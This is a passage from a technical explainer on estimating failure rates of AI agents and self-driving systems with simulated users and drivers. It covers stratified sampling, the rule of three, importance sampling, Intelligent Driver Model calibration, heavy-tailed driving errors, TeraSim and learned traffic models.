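0.80 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.2%

A test with only cooperative users would give 0.5%. Simulating equal numbers from each group and taking a plain average would give 4.2%, because confused users would count for a third of the result instead of a twentieth. Confused users are the smallest of the three groups but account for the most harm, 0.5 of the 1.2 percentage points.

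The tester can simulate the groups in any proportions and still get the right answer by using the stratified estimator:

F̂ = Σ W_g × r̂_g

Here W_g is group g's share of real users and r̂_g is the failure rate in its runs. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which uses the same method to estimate average human ratings from a small sample, credits it to the statistician William Cochran, among others. If the runs are independent and group g gets n_g of them, the variance is

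Var(F̂) = Σ W_g² × r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g

The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far the estimate typically differs from the truth by chance. The tester could divide 1,000 runs among the three groups according to their shares or equally.

| Group | Harm rate | Runs by share | Standard error (points) | Equal runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5% | 800 | 0.25 | 333 | 0.39 |
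| Impatient | 2% | 150 | 1.14 | 333 | 0.77 |
| Confused | 10% | 50 | 4.24 | 333 | 1.64 |
| All users, weighted | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.34 | 1,000 | 0.34 |

The total is about equally precise either way. Equal allocation makes the cooperative group's rate less certain, which matters because that group has 80% of the weight, but with these numbers the gains in precision from the other two groups happen to offset the loss. Equal allocation also makes the estimate for confused users about 2.6 times as precise. The 95% interval for them runs from roughly 2% to 18% with 50 runs, and from about 7% to 13% with 333. A developer deciding whether to give confused customers a human agent would find the first interval nearly useless.

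If only the overall rate matters, the best plan is Neyman allocation, which gives each group runs in proportion to W_g √(r_g(1 − r_g)). Here, that is about 610 runs with cooperative users, 227 with impatient users and 162 with confused users, for a standard error of 0.29 points. Allocation by share would need about a third more runs to match it. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) found that Neyman allocation would gain only a few percent in simulations of customers clicking on an advertisement, since clicks were rare in every group. The gain is larger here because the groups' rates differ by a factor of twenty. Achieving it requires at least rough estimates of those rates, so the tester needs to run a small trial first.

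Rearranging the variance formula shows that a group with failure rate r needs r(1 − r)/s² runs for a standard error of s. Confused users would need 225 runs for a standard error of 2 percentage points.

All of this assumes that each run simulates a new person. A tester who writes one description of a confused customer and runs it 333 times learns a lot about that customer but little about confused people in general. With m runs per simulated person and a correlation c between runs of the same person, each run gives 1/(1 + (m − 1)c) as much information as an independent run. If the correlation is 0.1, 330 runs split evenly among ten confused customers give about as much information as 79 independent runs. Simulating more customers with fewer runs each would help more than adding runs with the same ten.

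### When a group has no failures

If none of the 50 runs with confused users ends in harm, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, which makes the result look certain. The rule of three gives a sensible upper limit. If the true rate of harm is r, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 50 runs without harm, the 95% upper limit is about 3/50, or 6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

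A 6% rate among confused users would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, as much as all the harm to impatient users does in the example. To show with the same confidence that a group's rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester would need 3,000 runs without a failure.

Autoware passed all 36 of its cut-in cases, but by the rule of three it could still fail up to about 8% of similar cases. Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar number of cases by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably pass others close to it, where "close" covers a smaller range around harder cases. This assumption is plausible when cases differ only in distance and speed, but it is harder to defend for conversations, where slightly rewording a request can change what a language-model agent does.

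### Rare failures

Ordinary sampling becomes hopeless when failures are very rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and counting each one for less. If real encounters have types distributed as p(t) and the tester draws from another distribution q(t), the estimate is

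F̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(tᵢ)/q(tᵢ)] × yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If drivers of a certain kind make up 1 in 10,000 encounters but 1 in 10 simulated ones, each crash with them counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The crash rate for Autoware came from a more elaborate version. At each dangerous moment, the simulator picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its risky manoeuvres more probable, while the other vehicles drive normally. To weight a run, it divides each manoeuvre's probability in normal driving by the probability it used, and multiplies these ratios together. However, the simulator decides which vehicle is dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the system under test. It will therefore make a manoeuvre little or no more probable if any human could handle it, even if this system can't.

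A tester can also use early failures to decide which people to simulate next. Kim and colleagues tested language models on arithmetic problems whose names and numbers could be varied. After each batch, they noted which values appeared in the failures and drew those values more often in the next one. In the best case, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. In that problem, a single number appeared in 81% of one model's failures. The study measured wrong answers, not harm, and an agent's failures with people may be less concentrated. If the first few batches also contain no failures of some important kind, the method won't direct later batches toward it.

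Weighting can make the estimate unreliable when the tester simulates too few ordinary people. Suppose the tester of the refund agent focuses so heavily on difficult users that only 1 run in 1,000 has a cooperative one. Cooperative users are 80% of the real population, so that run has a weight of 800. If the agent fails in it, the estimated rate from 1,000 runs jumps by 80 percentage points. Far more often the agent succeeds, and the estimate leaves out all the harm to cooperative users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even though the test is finding more failures than before. Kim and colleagues guard against it by drawing some of their cases from the original distribution. If a tenth of draws come from there, no weight can exceed 10.

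### What to report

A failure rate from simulated people means little unless readers can see who the people were. A report should state:

- **The population:** whom the simulated people represent, where their traits came from, and whether the population is representative or a stress population.
- **The weights:** each group's share of real users and of the runs, and whether each average is weighted. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows why this matters: one group made up 3.6% of its population of conversations and 33.3% of its sample.
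- **Results by group:** the number of runs, different simulated people and failures in each group, with an interval for the rate, or the rule-of-three limit if nothing failed.
- **The worst group:** its failure rate and how many groups the tester compared. If 20 groups all have a true rate of 2% and get 50 runs each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will show 6% or more. The tester should therefore repeat the worst group's test with new runs before treating it as unusually bad.
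- **Uncertainty about the weights:** how the total changes under other plausible shares.

Uncertainty about how common each type of user is can matter more than the number of runs. If confused users were 2% of the refund agent's customers instead of 5%, with cooperative users making up the difference, the agent's rate of harm would be 0.9%. If they were 10%, it would be 1.7%. With 10,000 runs allocated by share, the 95% interval from sampling alone would be about 1.0% to 1.4%, which is narrower than that range. The developer would then learn more by reading a few hundred real conversations to estimate how many customers are confused than by adding runs.

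More runs can't correct unrealistic behaviour in the simulated people. Hut and Masoero distinguish between the error caused by simulating too few customers and the error caused by simulating them badly. They simulated 1,000 customers for each of 67 real marketing experiments, and the simulations greatly exaggerated the effects of the advertisements. When they adjusted the simulated customers on 16 of the experiments, using the real customers' earlier behaviour, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. The experiments measured clicks rather than harm, but simulating confused users as less confused than real ones would bias a safety estimate in the same way, however many runs the tester did.

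## Simulating drivers with rules: varied parameters and rare errors

Rule-based traffic usually starts with a car-following model. Giving each driver different parameters produces different habits, such as following closely or hanging back, but hardly any crashes, because these models describe drivers who always pay attention. To make the traffic more dangerous, researchers have either made drivers deviate at random from the model, occasionally by a lot, or had them make specific mistakes, such as overlooking the car ahead.

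### The Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000. It gives a driver's acceleration as

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is her speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the gap she would like to have:

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

Here Δv is the speed at which she is closing on the car ahead. The other five letters are parameters that describe the driver.

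| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 35 m/s |
| T | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.2 s |
| s₀ | Gap she leaves in a stationary queue | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |

On an empty road, s is so large that the last term in the brackets vanishes. The driver pulls away with acceleration a and accelerates less and less as she approaches v₀. Behind another car, the last term makes her brake when the gap is too short for her speed. The part with Δv lengthens her desired gap when she is closing in on the car ahead, so she starts braking early. A driver with a higher b is comfortable braking hard and starts braking later.

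When following a car at a steady 25 m/s, the driver in the table settles 37 metres, or 1.5 seconds, behind it. This gap is longer than T, partly because she leaves 2 metres even in a queue and partly because she accelerates little when she is near her desired speed. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 5 m/s, her desired gap increases from 32 to 68 metres and she brakes at 3.9 m/s².

A simulator can use this formula to model many different drivers by drawing new parameters from a distribution whenever a car enters the road. With everything else unchanged, a driver with T = 0.8 seconds settles 26 metres back, and one with T = 2 seconds settles 60 metres back.

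### Fitting the model to individual drivers

The distributions of parameters should come from data on real drivers. To calibrate the model for one driver, a developer starts with a recording of her following another car. The simulation replays the recorded motion of the car ahead, while the model controls her car from the same starting point. The developer then adjusts the parameters until the simulated gap between the cars stays as close as possible to the recorded one. Repeating this for many drivers shows how widely the parameters vary.

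Chen, Jiang and colleagues did this with the 63 people who drove their virtual motorway. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and drove 12.7 kilometres in about eight minutes, using a steering wheel and pedals in a fixed seat. Each person was assigned one of four road layouts, three of which had a lane reserved for automated vehicles. The share of automated trucks in the traffic varied from 20 to 80% between a person's drives. From 241 drives, the researchers extracted 487 stretches of close following by 56 drivers, each at least 15 seconds long. Speeds changed too little within a stretch to determine all five parameters for each person, so they fitted T separately for each driver and used common values for the other four.

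At a typical speed of 26 m/s, the fitted drivers' steady gaps ranged from 1.0 seconds at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th, with a median of 1.6. Giving each driver her own T also reduced the average prediction error on stretches left out of the fitting, but only by about 4%, and the error fell for only 27 of 49 drivers.

Differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 77% of the variance, but the 77% is for heart rate. For the main driving measures, such as the share of time at short gaps, the range is 52 to 61%. For the fitted T, only 16% of the variance was between drivers, while 29% was between drives by the same person and 55% was between stretches of the same drive. Some of that 55% is estimation error, since 15 seconds of driving gives only a rough value of T. When the researchers used only stretches of at least 30 seconds, the share between drivers rose to 37%.

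A simulator can reproduce this pattern by drawing T in three stages:

log T = average + driver + drive + moment

The simulator draws the driver term once for each simulated person, the drive term once for each trip, and the moment term whenever that person settles behind a new car. If it drew the gap T only once per car, all the variation would become fixed differences between drivers. This would make no difference in a single short encounter, because the mix of gaps would be the same. It would matter when the agent under test shares the road with the same driver for ten minutes. The agent could learn to identify simulated tailgaters early and trust everyone else, although a real driver who hung back a minute ago may since have closed up.

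The study is better evidence that drivers vary than of the exact values to put in a simulator. The participants were mostly young students, and they drove wearing a headset. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite research in which people wearing headsets perceived distances as about three-quarters of the modelled ones, and a comparison in which drivers in simulators braked less hard and responded more slowly than drivers on real roads. Excluding approaches to merges, their participants had 113 close calls with the car ahead, and the simulator logged a contact in 44% of them. That is about 50 contacts in less than 3,000 kilometres, thousands of times the crash rate on real roads. The researchers recommend using the fitted parameters to compare drivers, not as values for real traffic.

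Even accurate percentiles don't show how many drivers follow dangerously closely. A normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.55 has 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.0 and 2.4 seconds. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1.55 seconds can have the same percentiles, but the normal puts 1.4% of drivers at gaps under half a second, about 30 times as many as the lognormal. The normal also gives roughly one driver in 1,000 an impossible negative gap. Data from 56 drivers aren't enough to determine how many people follow at half a second.

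### Drawing the parameters together

Fitted parameters can depend on each other, as Treiber and Kesting showed in a 2013 study that Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite. One reason is that different combinations can fit the same recording. At 25 m/s, a driver with s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.2 seconds has a desired gap of 32 metres, and so does one with s₀ = 7 metres and T = 1.0 seconds. If a simulator draws the two parameters independently from these drivers, it will sometimes combine s₀ = 2 with T = 1.0 and produce a driver with a desired gap of 27 metres, which is shorter than either original driver's.

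The two original drivers also behave differently in slow traffic. At 5 m/s, one wants a gap of 8 metres and the other 12, so a developer with only motorway recordings can't tell which of them to put in a traffic jam. This uncertainty was large in the virtual motorway study. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues repeated the fitting with other reasonable choices, such as a different error measure, the common value of s₀ ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 metres and that of b from 0.7 to 5.4 m/s². With everything else equal, a driver with the lowest b wants about 2.8 times as much extra distance when closing in on the car ahead as a driver with the highest b.

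Other links between parameters reflect real differences between people, like the one between reaction time and gap in the braking example. The simplest way to preserve both kinds of link is to give each simulated car all the parameters fitted to one real driver. But the simulation then contains nobody more extreme than the people in the sample, and a sample of 56 will usually miss rare types. A developer can instead fit a joint distribution, which includes the correlations and can generate new drivers, but its extremes depend on its assumed shape.

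### Why traffic counts are not enough

Calibrating individual drivers requires detailed recordings, while many roads already have sensors that count cars. But Zhao and Yu (2025) point out in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* that these sensors don't record how vehicles move between sensors. Very different drivers can therefore produce the same counts.

Suppose everyone in a lane travels at 25 m/s in cars 5 metres long. If all drivers are like the one in the first table, each car takes up 42 metres of road, including a 37-metre gap, and about 2,130 cars pass per hour. If instead half the drivers have T = 0.7 seconds and half have T = 1.7, their gaps are 23 and 52 metres. The average gap is still about 37 metres, so a sensor records the same speed and the same number of cars. If the car ahead stops hard, as in the braking example, and everyone reacts in 1.0 seconds, all the identical drivers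 stop in time, but the half of the mixed drivers who follow at 0.9 seconds crash.

Labelling a vehicle as human-driven or automated doesn't describe its behaviour well either. Zhao and Yu fitted a simpler car-following model to 40 human drivers on an 800-metre ring road and to commercial cars using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The two classes clearly differed. At a standstill, for example, most human drivers left less than 5 metres, while some automated cars left 15 to 20. But vehicles also varied a lot within each class, and Zhao and Yu conclude that two individual vehicles may differ more than the average human-driven and average automated cars do.

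That condition is weak, since two men can easily differ in height by more than the average man and woman do. The data don't show that variation within each group is generally larger than the difference between the groups, and the two groups also drove in different places. The data still give developers good reason to vary the automated cars in the background traffic as well as the human drivers, because a manufacturer's choice of following distance can matter to the agent as much as a person's.

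### Why the model's drivers don't crash

Whatever the parameters, an IDM driver reacts instantly to the exact gap and brakes harder without limit as it shrinks. With a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver in the first table would brake at about 650 m/s², or 66 times the acceleration of gravity. Simulators have to limit braking to what a car can do, but even then such a driver rarely hits anything ahead unless it suddenly appears right in front of her.

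Ordinary driving data can't reveal this fault. Chen, Jiang and colleagues added a reaction delay of half a second or a full second to the IDM, and neither version predicted the recorded driving better than the IDM without a delay. Routine following is so gradual that a driver who reacts late looks like one who reacts instantly, although the delay can determine whether a sudden stop ends in a crash. Models fitted to routine driving can also underestimate how hard people brake in an emergency. All four models fitted to each driver did so in a simulator experiment by Berghaus and colleagues, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite.

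### Random deviations with a heavy tail

The first way to produce crashes is to add random variation to the model's predictions. Researchers often draw this variation from a Gaussian (bell curve), in which large deviations are extremely rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested whether this is realistic. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the previous 2.4 seconds of traffic. The network also predicted a standard deviation to indicate how uncertain the acceleration was. They then divided the difference between the actual and predicted acceleration by that standard deviation.

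Their human driving data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and from CitySim, which covers intersections in the United States and a motorway in China. The automated vehicles came from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and several experiments with adaptive cruise control. In nearly all of these data sets, the deviations closely followed what the researchers call a shifted power law:

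x = c(δᵏ − 1), or equivalently δ = (1 + x/c)^(1/k)

Here δ is the share of moments with a deviation larger than x standard deviations, c is a scale, and k is a negative number that determines how heavy the tail is. The −1 is the "shift", which ensures that δ is 100% when x is zero. With c fixed at 5, k averaged about −0.21 for both human drivers and automated vehicles. With these values, the formula puts 3.7% of moments beyond 5 standard deviations, compared with fewer than 1 in a million under a normal distribution.

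Chen, Huang and colleagues then simulated motorway traffic, starting from situations in highD and drawing a new deviation for every car at every step. With the bell curve, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real US rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced about 70. With the shifted power law, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles, which didn't differ significantly from the real one. The result for automated vehicles was similar, at 1.3 per million miles against a real rate of 0.6 to 1.0.

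The bell curve clearly fails, but the power law's match is much less precise than it looks. The reported z-score of 0.88 implies that the simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and produced about four crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The comparison is also between simulated German motorway traffic and the crash rate for all American roads. Motorways tend to have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a simulated motorway that matches the national average may be too dangerous.

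The two simulations also differed in spread. The bell curve had a standard deviation of 1, but a shifted power law with c = 5 and k = −0.21 has one of about 2.2. A bell curve that wide would put 2.3% of moments beyond 5, not far from the power law's 3.7%. The shape matters much more further out, where the power law puts 0.14% of moments beyond 15 and the wider bell curve puts fewer than 1 in 100 billion there. Simulating the wider bell curve would have shown how many of the crashes depend on the heavy tail and how many result from larger random variation alone.

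### Does the tail come from mixing drivers?

A group of drivers can show a heavy tail even if no individual driver's behaviour does. Suppose 95% of drivers deviate from the prediction along a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the other 5% along one with standard deviation 3. The variance of the whole group is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4. A single bell curve with that variance would produce deviations larger than 5, in either direction, about 24 times in a million. The mixed group produces them about 4,800 times in a million, or 200 times as often, and nearly all of them come from the erratic 5%.

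Chen, Huang and colleagues pooled the deviations of all drivers, so their curves could partly reflect such a mixture. But a mixture can't fully explain the tails, because they also found one for an automated car whose simple controller calculated its acceleration directly from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The car's k was −0.127, which puts 0.4% of moments beyond 5. That share is far smaller than for the other vehicles but still thousands of times the share under a bell curve. Measurement errors or a network that underestimates its own uncertainty could also contribute to the tail.

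The best test would be to fit the curve to each driver separately and see whether the tail gets lighter. This needs long recordings of the same people. The highD drones filmed more than 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, but they filmed each one only as it passed, so a driver who is often erratic looks the same as an ordinary driver who briefly drives badly.

The answer affects how an agent can drive safely. If a few erratic drivers cause most of the danger, the agent can learn to keep away from a car that has just swerved. If everyone occasionally does something extreme, the agent needs a safety margin around every car. The power-law simulation represents the second case, since all its drivers have the same tail. It also draws a new deviation every 0.2 seconds, while a driver who looks at her phone fails to respond for several seconds. A simulation could match the size of single deviations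 and still contain too few long lapses.

### Adding human errors

The other approach builds such lapses in directly. TeraSim (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, adds specific errors and other disturbances to traffic that otherwise behaves normally. Each error has a condition that can trigger it, a behaviour that follows and a probability. For example, a driver may cause a rear-end collision if the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and at least 5 m/s slower.

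Liu and colleagues built their crash-rate test for Autoware on TeraSim and call it the Driving Intelligence Test. Its simulated drivers normally follow the IDM and a standard lane-changing model. The IDM uses two published sets of parameters, based on Waymo's data and on a US study that recorded 100 cars. The researchers add inattention by giving each driver a small probability, at every step, of ignoring one of her six nearest neighbours for a certain time (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). She may then pull out in front of a car she hasn't noticed or fail to brake for one that is slowing down. Drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs.

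The driver's habits also affect whether a lapse ends in a crash. Suppose a driver is following another car at 25 m/s and stops paying attention just as it starts braking to a stop. Once she notices, she brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows how long her lapse can last without a crash for three values of T, with the other IDM parameters as before.

| T | Gap when the braking starts | Longest safe lapse, car ahead braking at 4 m/s² | Longest safe lapse, car ahead braking at 3 m/s² |
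|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 26 m | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| 1.2 s | 37 m | 3.0 s | 3.9 s |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |

A simulation with realistic lapses but only average gaps would therefore miss the crashes that occur when drivers who follow closely have lapses of 2.5 to 3.0 seconds.

Errors by different people can also combine. In one TeraSim run, a simulated driver cut in sharply ahead of the car Autoware was driving. Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly. The driver behind failed to react and hit the car. Sun and colleagues blame the crash partly on Autoware's excessive caution. A test in which the driver behind always paid attention would not have revealed this weakness.

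### Tuning errors to crash records

Nobody can directly observe how often drivers overlook each kind of hazard, so Liu and colleagues work backwards from crash records. They first run the simulation with initial guesses and count how many crashes of each type each error causes. If A_ki is the rate of crash type k due to error i, and I_i is the factor by which they change that error's probability, the predicted new rate is

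R̂_k = Σ A_ki × I_i

They choose the factors that bring these predictions closest to the recorded rates. Suppose ignoring the car ahead causes 0.8 rear-end crashes per million miles. Missing a red light causes 0.6 junction crashes and 0.2 rear-end crashes, when other cars brake to avoid the driver. If the records show 1.4 rear-end and 0.9 junction crashes, drivers should miss red lights 1.5 times as often, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Missed red lights then cause 0.3 rear-end crashes, so ignoring the car ahead must cause the other 1.1, which requires a factor of 1.1/0.8, or about 1.4.

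The formula assumes that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is reasonable for crashes that need one rare error. The TeraSim crash needed two, a careless cut-in and a late reaction, and doubling the probability of each would make such crashes about four times as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment until the crash rates settle.

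Liu and colleagues report in Part II that, after tuning, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor. Because the researchers had tuned the errors to Michigan crash records, this agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked, although they present it as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. Predicting crashes in a state or period they hadn't used would be a stronger test. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

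The choice of crash records also affects how bad an agent looks. Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times a human rate of 1.86 per million. Liu and colleagues later reported a multiple of about 1,000, but they used a human rate of 3.00 per million. At that rate, Sun and colleagues' estimate would be about 1,400 times the human rate. An uncertainty of this size hardly matters for Autoware, but it would matter greatly for a system that performed about as well as people.

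### The right total for the wrong reasons

A model can produce the correct number of crashes and still mislead a developer about how to prevent them. Suppose the three drivers in the last table are equally common and the agent ahead brakes at 4 m/s². In model A, lapses last 2.8 seconds, so only the closest followers crash. In model B, lapses last 6 seconds, and all three kinds of driver crash. If lapses are three times as frequent in model A, both models produce the same number of crashes, all of them rear-end collisions. A developer who tuned the lapses to match crash records could end up with either model.

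Now the developer changes the agent so that it brakes at 3 m/s². Model A's crashes disappear, because even the closest followers can now have a lapse of 3.3 seconds without crashing. In model B, everyone still crashes. Both models matched the records before the change, yet the change appears to solve the problem completely in one and to be useless in the other.

The Driving Intelligence Test may have a problem of this kind. The researchers cite a US survey that attributes 41% of crashes to failing to recognise a hazard, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the car and 7% to sleep and similar causes. If inattention causes all the simulated crashes, then simulated drivers must be inattentive more than twice as often as real ones to match the real crash rate, all else being equal. An agent that flashed its lights to warn inattentive drivers would then seem more useful than it is, since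 a warning does little for a driver who has seen the agent but misjudged her speed.

A developer can reduce this risk by testing the agent with several error models that all match the crash records but differ in how long lapses last or which mistakes drivers make. If the agent is safer than its predecessor under all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about causes. If it is safer under only some of them, the developer needs data on the lapses themselves, such as recordings of where drivers were looking.

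Simulated drivers can also be checked against the last seconds before real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a crash into four stages: the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds and collides. In real crashes, drivers increasingly braked as the collision approached. In two earlier methods for generating dangerous scenarios, the other driver mostly kept accelerating towards the agent and hardly responded. Testing an agent only against such drivers can make a conflict look unavoidable when a real driver would have braked.

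Their own system, CrashSim, uses a generative model trained on ordinary driving instead of rules. It looks up a real crash that resembles the current traffic situation and uses that crash's timing and movements to guide the model. The simulated drivers noticed danger and braked much more like real drivers than those in the earlier methods did, and the mix of crash types was closer to official statistics. Some agreement is expected because real crash records also guided the generator. The researchers used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which revealed clearer safety differences between five driving systems than ordinary recordings did. Like any stress population, these simulated events don't show how often a system would crash on the road.

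## Replacing rule-based traffic with drivers learned from data

To build traffic from rules, a developer has to name each way drivers differ, such as their following distance, and find out how common each difference is. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that rule-based models capture the overall flow of traffic but struggle to reproduce the full range of individual behaviour. Alternatively, a developer can train a neural network on recorded trajectories and use it to control the simulated cars. The network can learn differences that nobody has named, but only if they appear in the recordings.

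### Many futures from one moment

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 moments when a car is about to merge in front of another, all with similar speeds and gaps. In 700 of them the driver behind slows down, and in 300 she speeds up to close the gap. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is a driver who roughly holds her speed, although hardly any of the drivers did that. Researchers therefore usually train the model to give each possible movement a probability, and the simulator draws one according to those probabilities. In 100 simulated merges, about 30 drivers then close the gap. The model reproduces the combined effect of impatience, lateness and poor judgement without having a setting for any of them.

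One way to learn drivers from data is next-step prediction, which resembles how a language model writes text word by word. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 2,048 movements, each lasting half a second. A network uses the map and everyone's recent motion to predict how likely each road user is to make each movement. The simulator draws one movement per road user from these probabilities, updates the scene and repeats. The other drivers can respond to the agent under test because each draw depends on the updated scene.

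Simulators often draw only from the most likely movements, as all the learned models in that comparison did. This avoids absurd behaviour but can also remove rare human behaviour. If a sudden swerve is never among the candidates, no simulated driver will make one, however many simulations the tester runs.

Diffusion models start with random noise in place of the cars' future paths. A network trained to remove noise from recorded paths turns it into plausible traffic step by step, and different starting noise gives a different future. If the model produces the whole future at once, the cars can't respond to anything unexpected. A newer design called Nexus gives each car and each moment its own noise level, so the simulator can insert what has just happened and the model can revise the rest. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared Nexus with a diffusion model that lacks such updates,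 using the same driving system in both tests. The rate of collisions with that system was 1.75% for Nexus and 8.92% for the other model.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

A third method needs far fewer recordings. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. With these rewards alone, the cars drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the imitator:

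penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a) × ln[h(a)/m(a)]

Here h(a) is the imitator's probability of making movement a in a given situation, and m(a) is the new network's. Suppose the imitator eases off 70% of the time and closes the gap 30% of the time. The sum is 0.15 if the new network closes the gap 10% of the time, but 1.46 if it does so only 0.1% of the time. The sum therefore penalises nearly eliminating a human behaviour much more than making it less common.

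This preserves only the variety in the 30 minutes of recorded driving. All of it came from expert drivers in Waymo's own vehicles, because those recordings were the cleanest and the researchers couldn't be sure how well other people drove. That choice is sensible for training a self-driving car, but in a safety test it would make the simulated drivers idealized.

Self-play can also adapt simulated traffic to a city without recordings of people driving there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on driving in Boston practised on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The share of drives that reached their destination rose from 42% to over 90%, though this doesn't measure harm. However, a map doesn't show local customs, such as Pittsburgh's custom of letting left-turning cars go first. All the cars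 also share one network, so they differ only in their situations and in the simulator's random draws.

### How the Waymo realism score works

Several of these studies measure realism with the score from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a public competition for simulated traffic. It measures how probable the recorded future was according to the model:

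1. The model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. The scoring program calculates nine measures for each road user. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and the same two for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether there was a collision), and two describe position (distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road).
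3. For each measure, the program makes a histogram of the values in all 32 futures. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as its recorded speed at some moment, the likelihood for that moment is 0.25.
4. It averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the result back. A car with a likelihood of 0.25 half the time and 0.04 the other half gets 0.10.
5. It takes a weighted average of the nine measures, in which collisions and leaving the road count double, and then averages over all scenes.

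A model that repeats one good future 32 times scores lower than one that produces a realistic variety of futures. Montali and colleagues compared the two using the same underlying model, and variety raised the score by 11%.

In the 2023 competition, cars that simply kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. The recorded driving itself, copied 32 times, scored only 0.722 because the histograms pool all moments of the simulation. If a car drives at 10 m/s for four seconds and 5 m/s for another four, half its speeds fall in each of two bins, so a perfect copy gets 0.5 for speed. Waymo has since revised the score, for instance by adding a red-light measure, and newer results can exceed 0.722.

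### Rare and inconsistent drivers

The score barely reflects rare behaviour. If one recorded scene in 10,000 contains a collision, a model whose drivers never collide can lose at most 2/11, the weight of the collision measure, on that scene. This lowers its average by less than 0.00002, yet that scene may matter most for safety. The recordings contain few such events, and several competitors deliberately chose futures with few collisions. Montali and colleagues object that distracted drivers exist in real traffic. They also warn that discarding simulated collisions afterwards can remove those caused by the agent under test, which would make it look safer than it is.

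The score also doesn't measure whether a simulated driver keeps the same driving style over time, which matters when the agent meets that driver more than once. If 30% of drivers always close the gap when someone merges, 30% will do so three times in a row, compared with only 2.7% if every driver closes it at random 30% of the time. An eight-second scene is too short to reveal the difference, and pooling the histograms discards much of the order of events even within the scene. A network that receives only the last second of motion may also lose the information that a driver was aggressive a minute ago.

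Even common behaviour can get a high score for the wrong reason. A recorded driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect, so a model can learn to stop when there is no obstacle. In one example from Wang, Xiang and colleagues, a simulated car that slowed to a stop on an empty road scored 0.6120 because the recorded car had also slowed, while a version that kept driving scored 0.5103.

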